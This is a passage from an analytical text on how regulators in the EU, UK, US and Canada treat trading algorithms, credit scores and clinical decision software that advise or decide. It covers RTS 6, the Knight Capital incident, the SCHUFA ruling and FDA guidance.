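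Article 5 of RTS 6 covers testing before a firm launches or substantially updates an algorithm. Paragraphs 2 to 5 contain the main duties. A person designated by senior management must authorise the launch. The firm's methods must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, obeys the trading venue's rules, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off where necessary. The firm must also adapt its tests to the markets where the algorithm will trade. Article 5(6) limits these duties to "trading algorithms leading to order execution."

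This is probably the clearest statement in financial regulation of the difference between advising and deciding, and SR 26-2 has no equivalent for bank models. But Recital 6, which explains the rule's purpose, limits the exemption to "pure" investment decision algorithms, whose orders people execute without automation. An algorithm that chooses shares and passes its choices to an execution algorithm does not qualify. Even an exempt algorithm needs a clear method for development and testing under Article 5(1) and a record of material changes under Article 5(7).

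The EU's rules on algorithmic trading do not cover algorithms that only inform a trader of an opportunity, provided that execution is not algorithmic either. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explained this in *Algorithmic trading* (2017), a published answer to a question from the market. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) repeats the point and adds that a firm is engaged in algorithmic trading if software sets the price, quantity or timing of an order, even when a trader must authorise every order.

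| What the software does | Algorithmic trading? | Do Article 5(2) to (5) apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a trader, who sets the terms and places the order by hand | No | No |
| Sets the terms of an order that people execute by hand | Yes | No |
| Sets the terms; a trader approves and the order goes out electronically | Yes | Probably |
| Sets the terms and sends the order | Yes | Yes |

In the third row, ESMA's approach differs from the test of asking what happens if the person does nothing. By that test the software only advises, because no order is placed until the trader approves it. ESMA looks instead at who chose the order's terms, because it considers those terms the source of the risk. This seems safer when a trader approves orders too quickly to check them.

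In its *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS objects to ESMA's broad reading on the grounds that many investment firms have no direct connection to a trading venue. CMS also finds it unclear who is responsible when one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it.

### Controls on algorithms that execute

The European Commission requires firms to test trading algorithms before launch in an environment separate from live trading. Firms must also run conformance tests to check that an algorithm interacts properly with the trading venue's matching system (the software that pairs buyers with sellers) and processes the venue's data correctly.

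A separate test environment cannot fully reproduce how other traders will react. Article 8 therefore requires firms to set limits before deployment on the number of securities an algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. The recitals call for cautious limits and closer monitoring at this stage.

Article 15 adds controls on orders before they reach the market:

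- Price collars block or cancel orders outside a set price range.
- Maximum values and volumes stop unusually large orders.
- Message limits cap the number of orders, changes and cancellations a firm can send.
- Execution throttles disable a strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on.

With a throttle, the system stops first and the escalation comes afterwards, when a person decides whether it should restart.

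Firms must have "hard blocks", ESMA's term for limits that the trading desk cannot lift. Traders must not be able to get around a hard block by splitting the order. ESMA also recommends "soft blocks", which warn the trader at a lower threshold and can be dismissed. A firm may send an order that its controls have blocked only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must first verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

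Tight limits will also stop some sound orders. The threshold formula from medicine shows why a firm might accept this. Suppose blocking a sound order costs $100 and letting a faulty one through costs $10,000. The firm should then block any order with more than about a 1% chance of being faulty, since 100 / (100 + 10,000) is roughly 0.01. ESMA expects firms to count how often each limit triggers, which helps them find limits that are too tight or too loose.

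Article 16 still requires people to monitor the trading. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must watch it in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds. If an alert took the full five seconds, the algorithm in the SEC's example would have sent 5,000 orders worth $30 million before it appeared.

Article 12 requires a kill function that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue. The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel selectively. The kill function cannot reverse completed trades. A faulty algorithm could also keep sending new orders after the cancellation, so the firm needs a way to shut down the algorithm itself. Article 14 requires that it can do so without disrupting the market.

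Every year, the firm must validate its algorithms, governance and continuity plans. The risk management function writes the validation report, the internal audit function checks it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. The firm must also stress-test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

None of these controls sets a standard for how accurately an algorithm predicts prices. The Commission based the testing duties on the harm an algorithm could do to orderly markets. An algorithm that picks bad investments mostly harms the firm using it and the firm's clients, while one that floods an exchange with mistaken orders also harms other traders.

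### The American market access rule

SEC rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system to have controls that reject certain orders. These are orders above preset credit or capital thresholds and orders whose price, size or duplication suggests a mistake. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

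The American rule does not distinguish between algorithms that advise and algorithms that execute. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the rule covers orders typed by a trader as well as those generated by a computer. Manual checks are enough only when people handle the whole trade by hand, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades in person. If an electronic system helps execute the order, the controls must be automatic. The rule has no equivalent of the detailed tests in RTS 6, although its general duty to manage risk can cover how a firm installs software.

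During the consultation, one commenter proposed measuring a broker's exposure only from completed trades. The SEC insisted on counting orders as they enter the market, because exposure builds up so quickly. It let brokers use a risk model to discount orders that are unlikely to result in trades. A broker that does so should keep checking the model's accuracy, because a model that underestimates how many orders will result in trades would loosen the limit without anyone having decided to raise it.

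### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460 million through a software fault about a year after the rule began to apply to it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, explains how this happened.

The fault was in SMARS, a router that filled customers' orders, called parent orders, by sending one or more smaller child orders to trading venues. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

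In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. Its staff wrote new code to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated it. They installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation.

The program began on 1 August. At about 8:01 that morning, an internal system started sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

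When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

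Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring tool did not display limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

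Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Orders with the reused flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

If the positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second and would have passed the $2 million limit in less than one second, too fast for any person to react. The same problem arises with time-critical medical software. If an alert had appeared after five seconds and someone had disconnected SMARS a minute later, Knight would have held about $160 million of unwanted positions and, at the same ratio of losses to positions, lost about $11 million. A fast human response would therefore have avoided most of the loss, but only if someone had received a clear alert and had the authority to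 disconnect the system without first finding the cause.

Escalating the emails was much more likely to work before the market opened, when staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate them. After that, Knight needed an automatic limit. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which would have exposed the fault. Knight had controls in the systems that fed SMARS, but they could not catch an error that arose inside SMARS itself. A price limit in SMARS did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the open.

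Testing the new code more thoroughly would not have revealed the missed server, because the code worked wherever Knight had installed it. Customers had chosen the original trades and SMARS only decided how to carry them out, but those decisions alone were enough to put the firm in danger.

In its reviews, Knight had largely listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not examine its defences against mistaken orders more broadly. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

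ESMA now expects firms to apply limits to both parent and child orders, and to check that the child orders together do not exceed the parent. Its stated reason is that the executing algorithm could loop, as Knight's did.

### Supervisors on AI in trading

Firms still have trouble with the older controls. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how a sample of firms that trade on their own account complied with RTS 6 in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that many of the ten firms had improved their governance since 2018, but the regulator found material weaknesses in compliance oversight, testing and surveillance for market abuse. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used attestations, or formal confirmations,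 with two firms to make sure they made progress.

ESMA's non-binding 2026 briefing relies on these same controls for AI. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so ESMA asks national supervisors to check how firms cover it in their yearly validation. One concern is that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. ESMA considers it good practice for a firm to think about retesting whenever it retrains a machine-learning component.

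Another concern is AI that produces trading signals, which at some firms a conventional algorithm turns into orders, often without human intervention. When no person reviews the signal, the two programs together make the decision. ESMA expects firms to consider the full range of signals their systems might act on when they set pre-trade limits, which is difficult when a model's outputs are hard to predict. A cap on total exposure is easier to rely on because it works whatever the reason for the trade.

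ESMA also wants trading algorithms to be explainable and compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of them, but CMS notes that many AI tools may not be explainable. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI trading as high-risk, although ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually. Credit scoring is already on that list, so the Act can impose stricter duties on a score that a loan officer may be free to ignore than on an AI system that trades by itself.

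## When the law treats a score as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have a legal effect on a person or affect them to a similar degree, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

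Article 22 can apply to advisory models as well as decision-making ones. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled that a company can make an automated decision just by producing a score, even when another company refuses the loan. So having a loan officer look at each score before refusing anyone may not be enough to avoid Article 22.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA sells scores that estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. It assumes that the person will behave as people with similar characteristics did.

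A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its methods, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information, and that its customers decided whether to sign a contract.

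The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

Article 22 has three conditions, and the CJEU found that the score met all of them:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its recitals say that a decision "may include a measure" affecting someone. The court considered this broad enough to include calculating a probability that a person will repay.
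- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically.
- The effect must be legal or similarly significant. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself a decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The second condition therefore applied to how SCHUFA produced the score, regardless of whether a bank employee handled the application later.

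The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the applicant could be left without an explanation she had a right to.

This reasoning depends heavily on what the lender does. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, noted that refusing credit was more clearly a decision than producing a score, and that the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how lenders used the scores. Suppose one bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, while another treats the score as one of ten factors and often lends to these people anyway. The same score could be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first bank but not the second. To know its legal position,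 an agency would have to find out how its customers use its scores.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the ruling extends Article 22 to service providers that generate scores. Such a provider needs one of the article's three permissions, because the CJEU read the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The German court looked for permission in national law but had serious doubts about the relevant provision, which regulates the use of scores and not their production.

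National law that authorises the scoring must include safeguards. According to the CJEU, these include appropriate statistical methods, measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors, and protection against discrimination. Together they amount to a legal duty to validate the score. The person being scored must also be able to obtain human intervention, express their own view and challenge the result, which requires a route for escalating individual cases.

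### What the person must be able to understand

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with the explanation. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, told CK that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The information it gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, and another court later saw clear signs that it did not match the profiling that had led to the refusal.

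An expert appointed by the second court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that produced the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before CK's score and the six months after it, so CK could check the explanation.

The CJEU held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. However complex the model, they must be able to understand which data the company used and how it reached the result. Giving them a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

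The court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is 10% or more, and an applicant scores 12%. A useful explanation might be that her score would have been 8% if she had not missed two payments last year. Validators can check this the same way they check the reasons in an American refusal notice. If a credit agency produces the score and the lender sets the cutoff, the agency can explain the change from 12% to 8%, but it may not know that the lender would then have approved her.

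Trade secrets do not automatically override the right to an explanation. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. For each version of its model, a company should therefore keep both a plain explanation for the people it scores and full technical documentation that an authority could use to check it.

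### A proposal to relax Article 22

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with rules on when those decisions are allowed. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

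The proposed change to Article 22 may not survive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Neither Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists a change to the article among its main points. In late November, negotiations were still on hold until the European Parliament adopted its own position, so the existing article continues to apply.

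### "Materially influencing" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Under Article 6(3), however, a listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would interpret all four narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for could be exempt, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" to the person assessing them would probably not be, because the label involves a judgment about the case.

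Under the Commission's draft, any specific recommendation or evaluation of a case plays a "decisive role" and so cannot count as mere preparation. This is much broader than the ordinary meaning of a decision, since it covers even a recommendation that officials reject half the time.

A provider cannot obtain an exemption just by requiring a person to approve the output, but human review may help to show that the software's task is minor. For example, the Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, if the official must also review the relevant information in the reports. If several components together materially influence a decision, the Commission would assess them as one system, much as ESMA considers trading signals together with the algorithm that executes them.

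None of these exemptions covers an ordinary consumer credit score. Under Article 6(3), they don't apply to any system that profiles people, and a credit score does this by evaluating a person's economic situation. A score for consumer loans is therefore high-risk even if loan officers often ignore it.

According to the draft, the bank model described earlier would fall outside the high-risk category if the bank used it only to monitor loans it had already made. The model would be high-risk if the bank showed its score to a loan officer or used it to approve loans automatically, provided that it counts as an AI system under the Act. The draft also excludes models used solely for special loans such as travel loans, which the Commission does not regard as an essential service.

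Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) summarises the duties. A provider, usually the organisation that develops the system, must manage its risks, document it in detail, assess whether it conforms to the rules and register it. A deployer, usually the organisation that uses it, must inform the people affected and assign competent staff to oversee it. A bank that builds and uses its own model has both sets of duties.

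Most of these duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the digital omnibus, changed the timetable. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that affect access to essential services.

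### Tests in the UK, California, Colorado and Canada

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with rules that came into force in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The rules allow significant automated decisions in most cases that do not involve sensitive data, but the person affected must receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

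California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. "Substantially replace" means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business that already uses such technology for significant decisions has until 1 January 2027 to comply. It must give notice beforehand and explain the technology's use on request. It must also let people opt out unless an exception applies, for example because the business offers an appeal to a qualified person.

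An earlier California draft would also have covered technology that substantially facilitates a person's decision. The regulator removed that provision after businesses objected to the cost. The final test is probably the narrowest of those discussed here, although it still covers decisions where the human reviewer looks only at the score.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act used a broader test. It covered AI that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one, which included output that assisted the decision and could alter its outcome. Lawmakers postponed the Act to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a law due to apply from January 2027. The new law covers technology only if it materially influences the decision. The EU AI Act uses similar wording for the opposite purpose, since a lack of material influence there helps a listed system qualify for an exemption.

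Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so it includes advisory models. The department rates the system's impact on a four-level scale. Higher levels have stricter requirements, including expert review of the system, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. The directive does not apply to private companies.

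### A lender that follows the score in 97% of cases

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 consumer loan applications, and the score recommends refusing 3,000 of them. Loan officers see the score and the applicant's file and may override the recommendation, but they follow it in 97% of cases.

The overall figure does not show how strongly the score determines refusals. If the 300 overrides are spread evenly, the officers approve 90 of the 3,000 low-scoring applicants and refuse 2,910, or 97%. If all the overrides favour low-scoring applicants, the officers refuse 2,700, or 90%. If only 500 applicants had scored low, the officers could have approved 300 of them and still followed the score in 97% of all cases, while refusing only 40% of the low-scoring applicants. For the SCHUFA test, the lender should therefore count how many low-scoring applicants are refused.

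It should also find out what its officers would decide without the score. If they would have agreed with the score 95% of the time anyway, it may have changed only 200 of the 10,000 decisions. Officers could decide a sample of cases first without the score and then with it, as in the Dutch study of kidney specialists.

Assume that the overrides are evenly spread and that the officers rarely depart from the score because they rely on it. The results would probably be as follows:

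| Law | Does it apply to this lending? | Main duties if it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, score from an outside agency | Very probably, since a low score nearly always leads to refusal | The agency needs legal permission, sound statistical methods, an explanation and a route to human intervention |
| GDPR Article 22, lender's own score | Depends on whether the officers really review each case | Similar duties, but they fall on the lender |
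| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027, whatever the override rate | Risk management, technical documentation, registration, notice and human oversight |
| UK Act | Depends on whether the officers' involvement is meaningful | Information, a chance to comment and contest, human intervention |
| California rules | Only if the officers fail one of the three requirements, and the data are not exempt | Notice, an explanation and an opt-out or human appeal |
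| Colorado law | Probably, from January 2027 | Notice, reasons for a refusal, correction of data and human review |
| Canadian directive | No, because the lender is private | A federal department using the same score would have to assess its impact and test it |

The difference between the two GDPR rows comes from SCHUFA. That case involved three parties, and the CJEU worried that the agency had the information while the bank took the final step. A lender that produces its own score has the information and makes the decision, so there is less need to treat the score as a separate decision. A court might still do so, because the CJEU's definition of a decision was not limited to outside agencies. If the court did not, the result would depend on the officers' part in the decision. European data-protection authorities advised in 2018 that a company cannot avoid Article 22 through token human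 involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

Under the law in Britain and California, a 97% agreement rate is not enough to establish whether the officers or the score make the decisions, just as it would not be for clinicians. Officers who override 10% of scores at random, without understanding what the scores mean, disagree more often but could still fail California's test. The lender needs evidence of what the officers read, how long they take and whether they catch mistakes.

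California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. This includes much of what lenders collect from people applying for personal loans, so many loan applications may fall outside California's rules even though the rules list lending as a significant decision.

### How broad the test should be

A broad test for when a score counts as the decision makes it harder to avoid the law by adding a human signature. If any human approval were enough, the cheapest way to comply would be to employ someone to approve scores without reading the files. Automation bias also weakens reviews by people who do read them. A broad test can also place duties on the company that knows how the score works, as the SCHUFA ruling did.

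Almost any analysis can influence a decision. A spreadsheet that compares an applicant's debts with her income helps a loan officer, and so does a chart of last year's defaults. If both needed the same documentation as a credit score, a lender might spend more on paperwork without protecting anybody. Canada limits this problem by applying its directive only to government and by imposing more duties on systems with greater impact. The EU AI Act limits it by listing particular uses.

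A broad test can also give lenders too little reason to keep good reviewers. If a lender has the same duties whether its officers check each case carefully or not at all, it can save money by removing them. California's test gives lenders a reason to keep trained officers who have time to read the file and authority to disagree, but a regulator then has to establish whether the officers really work that way.

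It seems better to use different tests for different duties. An inaccurate score can harm an applicant whether a system applies it automatically or an officer relies on it, so the duties to validate and explain a score should apply whenever it has a real effect on the outcome. A right to human intervention is most valuable when nobody has properly considered the case, so a narrower test is reasonable for that right. EU law will come fairly close to this split for consumer loans in December 2027. The AI Act will then require testing and documentation even for scores that only advise, while Article 22 of the GDPR reserves the right to human intervention for automated decisions, including scores on which lenders draw strongly.

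## How the FDA grades a model's part in a medical decision

EU data-protection law can treat a credit score as a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Medical regulators also ask how much a model influences a decision, but they consider the patient's condition, the time available and the type of data too.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Developers may need the agency's clearance or approval before they sell software that is a device. If the software doesn't meet the legal definition of a device, they can sell it without showing the FDA any evidence that it works.

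### The international grid of 2014

In September 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, proposed a way to grade software that has a medical purpose but is not part of a hardware device. The framework, in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), grades software by what its output contributes to a decision and by how serious the patient's condition is.

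The output can contribute in three ways:

- Software informs clinical management if its output will not trigger action immediately or soon. It might list treatment options or gather a patient's records in one place.
- Software drives clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment, for example by predicting a risk or picking up early signs of disease.
- Software treats or diagnoses if its output leads to action immediately or soon. It might detect a disease, or deliver therapy through a connected device.

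A condition is critical if the patient needs accurate or timely action to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. In a serious condition, accuracy is very important, for instance to avoid an unnecessary biopsy, but the patient's life does not normally depend on fast action. A non-serious condition progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
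|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact on patients and category I the lowest. Software that diagnoses a skin lesion as malignant or benign is in category IV. Software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement a clinician's other information, is in category III. The disease is the same, but the second program contributes less to the diagnosis. The category also depends on the condition. The IMDRF puts a risk score for colorectal cancer in high-risk people in category III, one for stroke or heart disease in category II, and one for migraine in healthy people in category I.

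The columns do not separate models that advise from models that decide. Software that analyses a scan to tell one type of stroke from another is in category IV, even if a neurologist chooses the treatment. A phone app that detects when a sleeper stops breathing and sounds a tone to wake them is only in category III, although nobody reviews its output before it acts. As with bank models, a model that advises can rank above one that decides because more depends on it.

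If lay people use the software for a serious condition without a specialist's support, the IMDRF treats the condition as critical, which raises the software's category. Whether users can see the software's inputs does not affect the category.

The grid has no legal force, and the IMDRF states that a category does not by itself imply specific regulatory controls. The grid also excludes software that controls hardware, such as the program that runs an infusion pump. The IMDRF has since published guidance intended to add to these concepts (IMDRF, 2025).

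### The four criteria in American law

In December 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a device. The FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is. Software must meet all four of these criteria to escape regulation as a device:

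1. Inputs: it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. Medical information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. Recommendations: it supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
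4. Independent review: its developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation, and so not to rely primarily on it.

A model that makes the decision itself cannot qualify for the exclusion, because the last two criteria require a professional who decides. The exclusion therefore divides advisory models into those the FDA regulates as devices and those it does not. Under the FDA's reading, software that advises patients or their carers is always regulated as a device, although other FDA policies may spare some of it from enforcement.

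### One recommendation instead of a list

The FDA counts a list of treatment options as a recommendation, even if the software ranks them. It does not count a specific diagnosis, treatment or directive, because it does not consider such an output to support the professional's judgment.

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares this with the previous guidance, from 2022. In that guidance, the FDA said that software offering a single option was a device, and it treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output. Both positions made things difficult for developers, because a probability is a single number and adding implausible diagnoses to make a list would not help anyone.

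The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. The software still fails the recommendation criterion, so it is still legally a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's commentary, describes such software as potentially "non-device", which is looser than the FDA's text. The difference matters to developers because the FDA can withdraw its discretion without a change in the law.

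The meaning of "only one option" is also unclear. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. Doctors can often choose between several reasonable antibiotics, so the FDA may be applying the phrase fairly generously.

### The same inputs with less time

The FDA illustrates the policy with software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test called BNP. The software gives a single estimate for a clinician to consider, and the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. If the software uses the same inputs to predict an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device.

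Both versions are advisory, because neither acts if the clinician does nothing. They differ in how long the clinician has to check the estimate. In a town hall on the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explained that the 24-hour version fails the independent review criterion because the clinician lacks time to consider the basis for the estimate.

| What the software gives a clinician | FDA's position | Reason |
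|---|---|---|
| Ranked treatment options for a type of arthritis already diagnosed | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis | Meets the criteria |
| Risk of future cardiovascular events | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | Fails only on recommendations |
| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Regulated device | Also fails on independent review |
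| Risk of future cardiovascular events, using genetic variants of no established relevance | Regulated device | Also fails on inputs and medical information |
| Ranked list of possible diagnoses based on an image | Regulated device | Fails on inputs and medical information |

The FDA used to treat time pressure as part of the recommendation criterion. In January 2026 it moved time pressure to the independent-review criterion, and it reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete leftover wording. Gonzalez and Newberger think the move changes nothing in practice, since failing either criterion makes the software a device. But the new enforcement policy applies only to failure to meet the recommendation criterion, so the move made clear that the policy does not cover urgent advice.

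The FDA's reasoning relies on the concept of automation bias. The agency distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA considers both more likely when the clinician must act urgently and has no time to weigh other information.

Gonzalez and Newberger object that developers cannot tell what time frame is long enough to avoid enforcement. The guidance gives no time frame for the cardiovascular estimate that avoids it. In its other examples, estimates of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant also avoid enforcement. A prediction of death during surgery or the hospital stay, based on near real-time measurements and intended to guide immediate action, is subject to enforcement. The FDA official said in March that a prediction of harm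 within 24 hours does not necessarily fail. Use in acute care does not automatically make software a device either.

How far ahead a model predicts doesn't determine how long a clinician has to decide, so a fixed limit on it would be easier to apply but would measure the wrong thing. A clinician may have all afternoon to consider a forecast for tomorrow morning, while a warning about next week could require a decision in five minutes. Developers would do better to establish how soon the clinician must act and how long it takes to check the advice, because a good explanation will not help a clinician who has two minutes for a check that takes ten.

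The two cardiovascular estimates also need separate validation because events are far rarer within 24 hours than within ten years, a reason the FDA does not discuss. Suppose 10% of a health system's 100,000 patients will have a cardiovascular event within ten years, spread evenly over that time. That is 10,000 patients, but only about three will have an event in the next 24 hours. If the 24-hour model wrongly flags 1% of the others, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms and correctly flag at most three patients. Good results for the long-term estimate would therefore not support the short-term one, even though the inputs are identical. To test the 24-hour version, developers would need an enormous number of records or a group at much higher immediate risk, such as patients who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain.

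### What the software must tell the clinician

To meet the independent review criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- which inputs it requires, how to obtain them and how good the data must be;
- how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
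- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

The explanation should be in plain language, even if the algorithm is complex or proprietary. The FDA also warns against overloading clinicians and suggests putting the information most relevant to the decision first. Developers may use another approach if it lets the clinician review the recommendation independently.

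Two of the FDA's examples show that whether a program is a device can depend on what it discloses. Both programs rank approved drugs using the outcomes of clinical studies and the patient's diagnosis and demographic details, and they could use the same formula. The program for cancer drugs, which is not a device, provides the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies the ones that best match the patient. It also shows the drugs' warnings. The program for depression is a device because it provides neither the full reports nor the best-matching studies.

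A large dataset does not make up for poor disclosure. In another example, software uses the radiologist's written report and the patient's record to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA still regards it as a device because the clinician cannot see which information it used from the record, whether the developers kept their test data separate from their training data, or which factors most influenced the recommendation.

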